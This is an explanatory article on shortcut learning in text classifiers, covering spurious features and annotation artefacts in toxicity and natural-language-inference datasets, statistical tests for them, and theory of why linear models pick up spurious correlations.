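# Shortcut learning from small and imperfect training sets: how text classifiers become biased and fail in use

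## What is a shortcut, and what makes a training set small or imperfect?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to learn a rule that works on the data its developers collected, and on more data of the same kind, but not on the task they intended. A filter for abusive comments may treat any mention of gay people as a sign of abuse. A program meant to judge whether one sentence contradicts another may react mainly to the word "not". Developers who discover such a fault often blame the training set for being too small or carelessly assembled, but it can have either problem without the other.

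### Training and testing a text classifier

A text classifier assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". To build one, developers collect texts, have people label them, and split the collection at random. They train the classifier on the larger part, called the training set, and test it on the rest, called the held-out split.

The program first turns each text into numbers. A simple model has one number per word in the vocabulary, 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not; a neural network computes a long list of numbers that can also reflect word order. Any property of the text that the model can draw on in this way is a feature. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the average error on the training examples as small as possible. For n texts x₁ … xₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise

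(1/n) · Σ loss( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

where f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's prediction and the loss is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. Research papers call this empirical risk minimisation; "standard training" is a plainer name. The formula leaves open how the model should arrive at a label. Two rules with the same average error count as equally good, even if one of them is absurd.

Many developers fine-tune a language model, which means they take a model already trained on a very large body of text and continue training it on their own, much smaller labelled set.

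Because the split is random, the test texts come from the same websites, months and annotators as the training texts. Scoring a model on them is an in-distribution test. An out-of-distribution test uses text from another source, time, place or group of writers, which is the kind of text most classifiers process in use.

### A running example

Suppose a small website labels 400 comments to train a filter, and 200 of them are toxic. The word "gay" occurs in 10 comments, and 8 of those are toxic.

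| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" occurs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| "gay" does not occur | 192 | 198 | 390 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The numbers in this example are made up, but the same pattern occurs in real data. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments, so a comment containing it was about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. Early classifiers trained on this collection gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

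A comment is toxic because of what it says to or about somebody. This is the core feature, the property that determines the label in every setting where the task is used. The word "gay" is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in this collection but does not determine it. Length can also be a spurious feature, since toxic comments in the Wikipedia data tended to be shorter. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) lists several more that are specific to language: negations and other function words, word overlap between a question and a passage, the answer's position in the passage, and writing style. A spurious feature is an annotation artefact if it got into the dataset through the way people wrote, selected or labelled the examples.

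A shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns from a spurious feature in its training data, for example "raise the toxicity score if 'gay' occurs". *UNMASK* (2026) points out that a trained model may rely on only some of the spurious correlations available to it, so a spurious feature does not necessarily lead to a shortcut.

There is no single agreed way to make this exact. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, a paper on choosing optimisation software rather than on text, offer a compact version. They split the input into a core part c and a spurious part s and require that

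in training: P(y | c, s) ≠ P(y | c)
in use: P(y | c, s) = P(y | c)

In the training data, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but in use it carries no such information. The spurious part can add information in training only if the core part leaves some doubt about the label, as it does when comments are ambiguous or labels are wrong. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) instead defines a core feature as one that completely determines the label, which rules out such doubt. It also lists three older definitions of a shortcut, based on failure on data from elsewhere, the lack of a causal link to the label, and sensitivity to tiny changes in the input made to fool the model.

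Which features are spurious also depends on the classifier's purpose. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) discuss the word "amazing" in film reviews. The word is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews, but not to someone who wants a machine to understand how people express opinions, because it also appears in sarcasm and after "not". For that second purpose, Gardner and colleagues treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. A website operator doesn't need such a strict standard, but still has to decide what the filter is for before anyone can call a rule a shortcut.

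### Aligned and conflicting examples

Among the 10 comments with "gay", the 8 toxic ones are aligned, meaning that the spurious feature suggests the right label, and the 2 harmless ones are conflicting, because it suggests the wrong label. The other 390 comments can be divided the same way, by treating the word's absence as a sign of "not toxic". This gives 198 aligned and 192 conflicting comments. But 49% of the comments without the word are toxic, so its absence is almost useless for predicting the label, and the groups to watch are the 8 aligned and 2 conflicting comments that contain the word.

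The rule "toxic if and only if 'gay' occurs" would by itself be right on 206 of the 400 comments, barely better than a coin toss. Any decent classifier therefore combines this word with many other features, and the word changes the decision on only a handful of comments. Shortcuts in text often have a small effect on average but a large effect on a few texts.

Papers often call aligned examples the majority group and conflicting examples the minority group, but these are not social groups. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied the task of telling blond hair from other hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond hair went with being a woman. The smallest group was blond men, although men are not a social minority. In the running example, all 10 comments mention the same word, and many may concern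 the same people. The 2 conflicting comments are in the minority group only because they are harmless. A group of people who write the texts or appear in them, such as speakers of a dialect or members of a religion, is better called a sub-population. Whether a shortcut harms a sub-population is a separate question.

Average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on small groups, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups they have defined. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reports that standard training reached 83.1% accuracy on average and 69.5% in the worst group on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity.

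### From a horse to a definition

Psychologists met this problem long before computer scientists did. In Germany in the early 1900s, a teacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Hans, that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, describes 102 tests in which the horse wore large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests where he could see the questioner, but in only 6% of the 35 where he certainly could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number.

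A test can expose reliance on a cue only if it removes the cue, and an earlier series with smaller blinders did not reliably do so. In 39 of its 108 tests, nobody could be sure whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as tests in which Hans could not see the questioner. By that count, Hans was right about half the time with his view blocked, so he seemed not to need the cue.

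*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the same behaviour in an image classifier with excellent test scores. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset had a source tag in a corner, and the classifier relied on the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

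A year later, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped such cases under one name and gave the field its common definition of shortcuts: decision rules that "perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions such as real use. They demonstrated this, also with images, by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fitted these pictures: shape, the number of white pixels, and location. The network used location, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes.

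### Overfitting and shortcut learning

This definition separates shortcuts from the more familiar problem of overfitting, which means fitting peculiarities of the training sample that do not hold in new data, even new data from the same source. For example, a filter that has learned to recognise individual training comments by a rare misspelling is overfitted. Testing on the held-out split reveals this immediately, but a classifier that relies on a shortcut still performs well on that split.

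| What the model has learned | Training score | In-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peculiarities of the sample (overfitting) | high | low | low |
| A shortcut | high | high | low |
| The intended rule | high | high | high |

The model that scores higher in training can do worse on test data. Tanaka and colleagues illustrate this with a toy case in which the spurious feature's relation to the label reverses between training and test. A model that relies on the core feature gets two training points wrong and every test point right, while one that relies on the spurious feature fits the training data perfectly but gets every test point wrong.

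People sometimes confuse overfitting with shortcut learning. Dixon and colleagues describe their problem with "gay" as overfitting and attribute it partly to insufficient data. Yet their baseline model scored 0.960 on 31,866 held-out comments, on a scale where 1 means that every toxic comment ranks above every harmless one. That looks much more like a shortcut as Geirhos and colleagues define it. In the running example, a held-out test would be even less likely to reveal the fault. A split of 100 comments from the same source would contain two or three comments with "gay" on average, and the average number of harmless ones would be 0.5. A filter that wrongly flagged every harmless comment with the word would therefore lose only about half a percentage point of accuracy, which is well within the variation expected by chance.

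The two faults can also occur together. Bayat and colleagues show that a model can use the shortcut for the examples that fit it and memorise the exceptions. Such a filter would label all 10 training comments correctly, the 8 by the word and the 2 by some accidental detail, but it would still label the next harmless comment about gay people as toxic.

### When a training set is small

Whether a training set is small depends on the number of features and the number of parameters in the model. SNLI, a well-known collection of sentence pairs, has a vocabulary of 28,000 items by the count of Gardner and colleagues, and a model that looks at words can choose among all of them. Compared with even a tenth of that vocabulary, 400 comments are few. If the model has enough parameters to fit every training label, including the wrong ones, the training error no longer helps to tell a good rule from a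 bad one.

It is easy to overlook that a dataset can be large for the task as a whole but have few examples from its rarest group, where the shortcut causes harm. The running example has only two harmless comments that mention gay people. The Wikipedia collection has 127,820 comments, but only 0.5% of them, about 640, contain the word "gay". If 9.6% of the collection was toxic, as in the held-out comments, roughly 270 of those 640 were harmless.

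### Three ways for a training set to be imperfect

Biased collection means that the way people gathered or wrote the texts tied a feature to a label. Gardner and colleagues model it as selective rejection. If half the comments containing "gay" in a pool are toxic, and a collector discards each harmless one with probability r and draws again, then the toxic share of the collected comments with that word is 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.75 that is 80%, the figure in the running example, and collecting more comments does not change it. Instructions that nudge hired writers towards certain phrases can have the same effect, even if nobody discards comments on purpose.

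Careful sampling cannot prevent every shortcut. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) distinguish correlations created by sampling from those that already exist in the world. If abusive writers on a site use "gay" as an insult, even a perfectly faithful sample of the site will contain the spurious correlation between the word and abuse.

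Wrong labels do more harm when they follow a feature than when they are scattered at random. Random mistakes add noise, and a large model can memorise them. Suppose instead that 3 of the 8 comments labelled toxic were in fact harmless, and hurried annotators had mislabelled them because they contained the word. The true count would be 5 toxic and 5 harmless, so the annotators' mistakes would have created the whole association between the word and toxicity. The held-out split would not reveal the problem, because the same annotators labelled it, and a model that repeated their mistakes would score well.

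Chance patterns can arise even when nobody makes a mistake in collecting or labelling the comments. In a group of only ten comments, 8 can be toxic by chance, just as ten coin tosses sometimes give eight heads. Chance patterns fade as the collection grows, but patterns caused by biased collection or systematic labelling errors do not. The counts in the table (8, 2, 192 and 198) are the same in all three cases, so the website's operator cannot tell from them alone whether more comments of the same kind would help.

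## Why do irrelevant words look predictive in a small sample?

We can use simple probability to calculate how often chance alone will make a word more common under one label, and how many comments we need to tell chance from biased collection.

### Luck

Half of the 400 comments in the running example are toxic. Suppose that some word, say "Tuesday", has nothing to do with toxicity. Each of its occurrences then falls in a toxic comment with probability 1/2, like a coin toss. Ten occurrences can fall in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. In 45 of them exactly eight comments are toxic, in 10 of them nine, and in one of them all ten. The probability of at least eight is therefore

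(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 56 / 1,024 ≈ 5.5%

That would be mildly surprising for one word chosen in advance, but a classifier can use every word in the collection. Among 1,000 uninformative words with ten occurrences each, about 55 would lean at least this far towards "toxic", and another 55 would lean at least as far towards "not toxic".

A collection of 400 comments contains many rare words, and chance affects these more than common ones. If half the comments are toxic, a word that has nothing to do with toxicity but appears in three comments has a one-in-eight chance of appearing only in toxic ones. A word that appears only once always matches the label of its comment perfectly.

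Words that look predictive by chance can easily outnumber the biased ones. Suppose that, in this kind of collection, 20 of the 1,000 words really do appear in toxic comments 80% of the time, and the other 980 are uninformative. About 14 of the 20 would show at least eight toxic comments in ten, and so would about 54 of the 980. About four out of five of the words that look predictive would then do so only by chance.

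If each word occurs 100 times, an uninformative word has about a one in 1.8 billion chance of reaching 80%. About 4% of uninformative words would still reach 59% by chance, but a 59% lean shifts a model's prediction far less than an 80% lean does.

Relying on lucky words is a form of overfitting, so the held-out split can reveal it.

### Biased collection

In Gardner and colleagues' rejection model, half of the pool's comments containing "gay" are toxic. When the collector draws a harmless one, they discard it with probability r and draw again. The toxic share of the collected comments can be derived in a few steps.

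Let f be the share of comments in the pool that contain the word. A single draw gives

a toxic comment with the word, kept: f/2
a harmless comment with the word, kept: (f/2)(1 − r)
a harmless comment with the word, discarded: (f/2)r

and otherwise a comment without the word, which the person also keeps. After a discard the process starts again from the beginning. Let T be the probability that the comment finally kept is toxic and contains the word. Either this happens on the first draw, or the person discards the first draw and it happens later:

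T = f/2 + (fr/2)T, so T = f / (2 − fr)

The same reasoning gives W, the probability that the comment finally kept contains the word, whatever its label:

W = f/2 + (f/2)(1 − r) + (fr/2)W, so W = f(2 − r) / (2 − fr)

The share of toxic comments among those with the word is T divided by W:

p = 1 / (2 − r)

The frequency f cancels out, and the result doesn't depend on the size of the collection. With r = 0.75, a person who draws 500 toxic and 500 harmless comments containing the word keeps all 500 toxic ones and about 125 harmless ones, so about 80% of the kept comments are toxic. With ten times as many comments, the share would still be about 80%, or 5,000 out of 6,250.

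Sample size affects only how close the observed share tends to be to p. The variance of that share over n occurrences is p(1 − p)/n, which here equals (1 − r)/(n(2 − r)²). With r = 0.75, the standard deviation is 12.6 percentage points at 10 occurrences and 1.3 points at 1,000. Gardner and colleagues' formula appears to have an extra square, which would make the standard deviation 2.5 times too small in this example but does not affect their conclusion.

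Nobody collects text in exactly this way. Gardner and colleagues offer the model only as an approximation of the outcome, but real collections can come close to it. Random samples of tweets contain little abuse, at most about 3% by one estimate, so researchers often search for topics that attract it. One widely used collection of 16,165 tweets, gathered this way, includes many sexist remarks about women as football commentators. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) ranked the collection's words by how strongly they were associated with abuse. "Commentator" came first and "football" third. In a nearly random sample of tweets, the top ten were all swear words, slurs and insults.

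Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on the football-heavy collection and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were. The collection contained very few harmless tweets about football, as if somebody had discarded them with a high r.

### A test that separates luck from bias

To decide whether a lean is too large for luck, Gardner and colleagues use a standard statistical test. They compare the observed share p̂ with the share p₀ that an uninformative word would have, and divide the difference by the variation that luck would produce:

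z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

In the running example p₀ is 0.5. For a word that stays at 80%, the formula reduces to z = 0.6√n.

| Occurrences | Toxic | Probability of at least this many if the word is uninformative | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 2.7 |
| 50 | 40 | 1 in 84,000 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 80 | 1 in 1.8 billion | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 800 | practically zero | 19.0 |

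The z-statistic relies on an approximation that is inaccurate for small n. Under this approximation, a z of 1.9 corresponds to a probability of about 2.9%, roughly half the exact figure for ten occurrences.

Anyone who tests many words also needs a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of words tested. For a 1% risk of any false alarm among 1,000 words, each word may have a risk of only 1 in 100,000, or a z of about 4.3. A word at 80% passes that threshold after about 50 occurrences. Since "gay" occurs in 10 of 400 comments, the website's operator would need to label about 2,000 comments for it to pass. The extra 1,600 comments would eliminate most words that look predictive by chance, but "gay" would stay at 80%, with strong evidence that the pattern is not due to chance.

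*ToMATO* (2025), which introduces a test of whether language models can work out what characters are thinking, applied the z-test without the correction to the answer options of four such benchmarks. It counted a word as biased if z was above 1.96 or below −1.96, and flagged between 1.16% and 6.04% of each vocabulary. These percentages are weak evidence of bias, because roughly 5% of reasonably frequent uninformative words would exceed those limits by chance.

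The test also assumes that each occurrence of a word is independent of the others. In the football-heavy collection, Wiegand and colleagues found that a single author had written 99% of the racist tweets, 1,915 of them by one count. If that person had a favourite phrase, the test would count hundreds of uses as independent and return a very large z, although the phrase reflects one person's habits.

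### Sentence pairs that give away the answer

The best-known biased datasets come from natural language inference. In this task, a classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction) if the premise is true. The label depends on how the sentences relate, so the hypothesis alone should usually reveal little about it.

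To build SNLI, the Stanford collection of sentence pairs, researchers showed photo captions to paid online workers and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as contradiction.

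Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier to label each pair of premise and hypothesis from the hypothesis alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network.

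Since these are scores on held-out pairs, lucky patterns in the training pairs cannot explain them.

Gururangan and colleagues trace many of the clues to the writers' habits. To write something that had to be true, people replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". To write something that might be true, they added a purpose or a cause, so "because" became a sign of the neutral label. Contradictions often contained "nobody" or "no", or described somebody as sleeping, which rules out nearly any activity in a photo. The word "cat" also signalled contradiction, probably because so many captions were about dogs. Several of these habits match the example in the instructions, which contains "animals" and "outdoors" and adds a purpose to the neutral sentence.

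Hypothesis length was also a clue. Counting punctuation marks as words, half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Every word of the hypothesis occurred in the premise in 8.8% of entailments, against 0.2% for the other two labels, apparently because some writers had just deleted words from the premise.

A list of words that seem to predict a label can include some that do so by luck and others that reflect bias in the data. Poliak and colleagues counted words in SNLI hypotheses and found that "opposing" occurred five times, always in entailments, and "Nobody" 52 times, always in contradictions. If three labels are equally common, an uninformative word that occurs five times has a 1 in 81 chance of having the same label every time, so a long vocabulary will contain some of these by luck. For a word that occurs 52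 times, the chance is about 1 in 2 × 10²⁴.

Gururangan and colleagues dealt with rare words by adding 100 to every count before ranking the words, which pushes rare ones down the list. Gardner and colleagues instead applied their z-test to SNLI's whole vocabulary of 28,000 items, with p₀ = 1/3 and a Bonferroni-corrected risk of 1%. They found far more artefacts than a ranking by strength of association would suggest. "For" and "to" had the strongest statistical evidence of a link to the neutral label, and "there" had the strongest for entailment. These words favour their labels only slightly, but they occur so often that chance is very unlikely to explain the pattern. At this threshold, a word with 10,000 occurrences counts as an artefact if it goes with one label about 35.7% of the time instead of 33.3%.

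To test whether models pick up such a small lean, Gardner and colleagues gave single words, with the other sentence left empty, to ALBERT, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the effect in full sentences could differ. On a dataset with about a hundredth as many examples, a different model shifted by only 2.2 points. They suspect that the smaller amount of data explains this, but the model and dataset also differed, and only experiments that vary the size of one dataset can isolate the effect of size.

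Poliak and colleagues ran their test on ten datasets. Seeing the hypothesis alone helped the model on six of them, and the gain was largest where people had written the hypotheses specifically for the dataset. But artefacts can also arise without human writers. In one dataset, a program made false statements by swapping words in a sentence, which often made the sentence ungrammatical. Of 50 hypotheses that the model correctly labelled as not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of those it correctly labelled as entailed.

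Hypotheses written by language models also contain wording that gives away the label. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, used SNLI's original instructions to have GPT-4 and two smaller models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, write hypotheses. Classifiers given only the hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the resulting datasets, against 72% on the human-written one. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, in a training set of 133,629 pairs. A classifier trained on human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on new human ones (72%), so GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain many of the same patterns as the crowd workers', and more consistently.

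SNLI still contains the old clues. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small pretrained model reaches 61.6% accuracy from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% from both sentences. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the strongest signs of contradiction are again "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

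### What is left after removing the content

Reviews and tweets that nobody wrote for a dataset also contain weak clues in unexpected places. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) deleted everything from their texts except stop words (very common words such as "and", "of" and "the"), shuffled the remaining words, and fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on the result. Each dataset had two equally common labels, so guessing would score 50%.

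| Texts | Training examples | Full text | Shuffled stop words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets (emotion) | 16,000 | 98.4% | 57.8% |
| Stanford film reviews | 6,920 | 92.4% | 60.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 8,530 | 85.2% | 60.5% |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 9,426 | 66.9% | 63.1% |
| IMDB film reviews | 20,000 | 94.2% | 68.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 448,000 | 97.6% | 77.3% |

The largest dataset has the highest stop-word score, so these clues don't arise by chance from small samples. Longer texts may contribute, since they contain more stop words to add up. The yes/no questions are the most surprising case, because shuffled stop words scored nearly as well as the full text.

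Liusie and colleagues argue that shuffled stop words should have no causal relationship with the label. This is slightly overstated, because their list, taken from a popular software library, includes "not", "no" and "very", and a film review with many negations may well be more negative. Still, a person who saw only these words in shuffled order would have little reason to trust any judgement based on them.

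A model can learn something from stop words even when it is trained on the full text. Liusie and colleagues trained BERT on complete IMDB reviews and then tested it on shuffled stop words. It scored 57.7%, and a model of the same design without pretraining scored 60.0%. The effect on BERT's decisions about other kinds of text was mild.

Punctuation can also look predictive. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) found that punctuation correlated strongly with toxicity labels in a collection of 25,000 tweets.

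### Is every correlation with a single word spurious?

Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label, so that p(y | xᵢ) is the same for every label y. They treat language understanding as such a task, which is why their strict standard counts even "amazing" in film reviews as spurious.

But "amazing" really is evidence that a reviewer liked the film. A perfectly random sample of reviews would show the correlation, without anybody discarding anything. If a share q of the texts with a word have the label in the pool, the rejection model gives

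p = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − r))

An observed 80% can come from q = 0.5 and r = 0.75, or from q = 0.8 and r = 0, so the z-test cannot distinguish biased data collection from a real pattern in the world.

A reply by Eisenstein (2022), *Informativeness and Invariance*, starts with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Yet replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually doesn't change the label, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein therefore distinguishes whether a word is informative, meaning that it correlates with the label, from whether the label would stay the same if somebody changed the word, a property known as counterfactual invariance.

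To show that the answers can differ, he builds sentences from three parts: a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. A positive review can read "the pizza is delicious" or "the pizza isn't disappointing". Suppose reviewers avoid the negated form 90% of the time, whether they are pleased or not. If half the reviews are positive, then 90% of the reviews with a favourable adjective are positive, even though the sampling is unbiased. To make both verb and adjective uninformative, reviewers would have to write "isn't disappointing" as often as "is delicious", which no real population does. Even in that dataset, changing "is" to "isn't" would reverse the label, so a word can affect the label without correlating with it.

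*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) draws a related distinction between two probabilities. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that a text's label would change if another word replaced it. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would change that label to the one being predicted. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model must use it, but only together with the words around it. In SNLI, "not" goes with contradiction partly because of its meaning and partly because writers found negation an easy way to contradict a caption. Hiding the word from the model would remove the bias caused by the writers' habit, but it would also make many examples impossible to classify.

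Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) show in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that the argument for competency problems also rules out too much. They consider a training set with four texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs equally often with each label, so the set passes the test. A model can still memorise the four pairs, and it would then get "not very good" wrong because it has learned that "very good" is positive. If single words are spurious because context can reverse them, so are pairs of words, and sarcasm can reverse whole sentences. But balancing every combination of words, up to the longest text in the dataset, would leave a model nothing to learn from.

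A website's filter, unlike a test of language understanding, can use any reliable evidence. A high z is therefore a reason to examine a word more closely, and someone who knows the task has to ask whether changing the word would change whether the comment is abusive. "I am a gay man" stays harmless if "tall" replaces "gay", so the filter loses no evidence of abuse by ignoring "gay" there. If a comment is abusive only because of an insult, replacing the insult can make it harmless, so the filter should keep the correlation between the insult and abuse, however large its z.

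## Why does a model choose the shortcut when the real signal is also there?

A filter that could identify what each comment says about its target would gain nothing from also counting the word "gay". Yet models often rely on a spurious feature even when the core feature alone would be enough to label every training example correctly.

A model's choice of the shortcut is commonly explained in two ways. One is that the core feature is noisy, so the most accurate rule for the training data also uses the spurious feature. The other is that the spurious feature is simpler, so training finds it sooner. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes tasks in which neither explanation applies. The core features completely determine the label, a simple weighted sum of them is enough to predict it, and the spurious feature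 points to the wrong label in some training examples. The models still relied on the spurious feature. The paper attributes this to two kinds of imbalance in the training data, which it calls geometric skew and statistical skew.

Their proofs cover linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. If the labels are +1 for "toxic" and −1 for "not toxic", the sign of the total is the prediction. The margin is the total times the true label, so it is positive if the prediction is right. The norm of a set of weights, a measure of their size, is the square root of the sum of their squares.

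Developers usually train such a model by gradient descent, which starts with weights at or near zero and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that reduces the loss. If one set of weights labels every training example correctly, many others do too. With unlimited training time, gradient descent approaches, apart from a common scale factor, the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. It does this even if developers don't explicitly tell it to keep the weights small.

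### Geometric skew

Suppose a training set has five toxic comments and five harmless ones. Each comment has a core feature, which is +1 if the comment is toxic and −1 if it is harmless, and a length feature, which is +1 if it is short and −1 if it is long. Length matches the label in eight of the ten comments. If these are the only two features, the smallest weights that give every comment a margin of at least 1 are 1 for the core feature and 0 for length. A positive weight on length would reduce the margin on the two comments where length points to the wrong label, and the core weight would have to grow to compensate. Nagarajan and colleagues begin with a case like this, in which a strong spurious correlation has no effect on the final classifier.

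Now give each comment one word that occurs in no other comment. The smallest suitable weights become:

| Feature | Weight (ignoring sign) |
|---|---|
| Core feature | 0.87 |
| Length | 0.07 |
| Unique word in each of the 8 aligned comments | 0.06 |
| Unique word in each of the 2 conflicting comments | 0.20 |

The squares of these weights add up to 0.87, compared with 1 for the classifier that uses only the core feature. The total is now smaller when the classifier uses length a little and memorises the two exceptions by their unique words. If the two conflicting comments were missing, length and the core feature would each get a weight of 0.47.

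With 800 aligned and 200 conflicting comments, the weight on length would fall below 0.001, because memorising 200 exceptions would add a lot to the norm of the weights. But this depends on the core feature being a single clean number. In real data, a model has to build the core feature from many numbers, and some examples are harder to fit than others. Nagarajan and colleagues found, on handwritten digits and small photographs, that the norm needed to fit the training set from its core features alone grows with the size of the set. They do not prove why, but suspect that larger sets contain rarer and harder examples.

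Since conflicting examples are few, a classifier can fit them alone with much smaller weights than it needs for the whole training set. This gap is the geometric skew. Let R be the norm needed to fit only the conflicting examples from core features, divided by the norm needed to fit all examples from core features. For a spurious feature with the values +1 and −1, the weight w on that feature in the smallest-norm classifier satisfies, in simplified form,

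1 − 2√R ≤ w ≤ 1/R − 1

If R is 0.04, its square root is 0.2 and w must be at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature in an aligned example with a margin of exactly 1 then lowers the margin by at least 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, to −0.2 or below, and the prediction becomes wrong. The same happens for any R below 0.0625, because w must then be above 0.5.

When R is 0.25 or more, the lower bound is no longer positive, so it guarantees nothing. As R approaches 1, the upper bound on the weight falls towards zero. In the example with ten comments, R is 0.86 if the unique words count as core features, so the weight on length can be at most 0.17. The full theorem includes small constants, and Nagarajan and colleagues intend the bounds to show the direction of the effect rather than exact values.

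They also tested the prediction by adding an artificial feature to pictures of digits and training a linear classifier to separate 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In the test pictures, this feature always indicated the wrong label. The more often the feature had matched the correct label in training, the lower the test accuracy was.

### Statistical skew

Real training stops after a limited time, and this creates a second problem, even in the case with only two features and nothing to memorise. At the start all weights are zero and every example has the same loss. The first step therefore moves each weight in proportion to the average of the feature times the label. For the core feature, this average is 1. For a spurious feature with the values +B and −B that agrees with the label in a share p of the examples, it is

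pB − (1 − p)B = (2p − 1)B

With p = 0.9, this is 0.8B. If B is 1, the first step gives the spurious feature 80% as much weight as the core feature, although the spurious feature is wrong in a tenth of the examples.

After that, the aligned examples have larger margins than the conflicting ones and contribute less to each step, so the balance shifts towards the core feature. But the steps also get smaller as the loss falls. If the loss is e^(−margin) and B is 1, the weights have an exact solution, where t is the training time (the number of steps multiplied by their size):

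core weight + spurious weight = ln(1 + 2pt)
core weight − spurious weight = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

For p = 0.9, this gives:

| Training time t | Spurious weight as a share of the core weight |
|---|---|
| Start | 80% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 8% |

Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this share shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, and that a stronger spurious correlation makes it shrink more slowly. Halving the share requires roughly squaring the training time. In this example, the spurious weight rises towards 1.1 and never falls. Its share shrinks only because the core weight keeps growing.

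With a share of 26%, the spurious feature doesn't cause errors on examples like those in training, because the core feature outweighs it. The prediction becomes wrong if the spurious feature points to the wrong label and either it is about four times as strong as in training or the core feature is about a quarter as strong.

Most real datasets have both skews, so Nagarajan and colleagues designed an experiment to separate them. They made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that indicated the right label in one copy and the wrong label in the other, so the feature was useless for predicting labels in this control set. They then duplicated the images in which the feature matched the label until there were ten for every conflicting one. Duplication does not affect the geometric skew, because a classifier that fits an image also fits its copies. Even so, networks trained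 on the duplicated set performed worse than those trained on the control set when the researchers changed the strength and direction of the spurious feature. This happened with both handwritten digits and small photographs.

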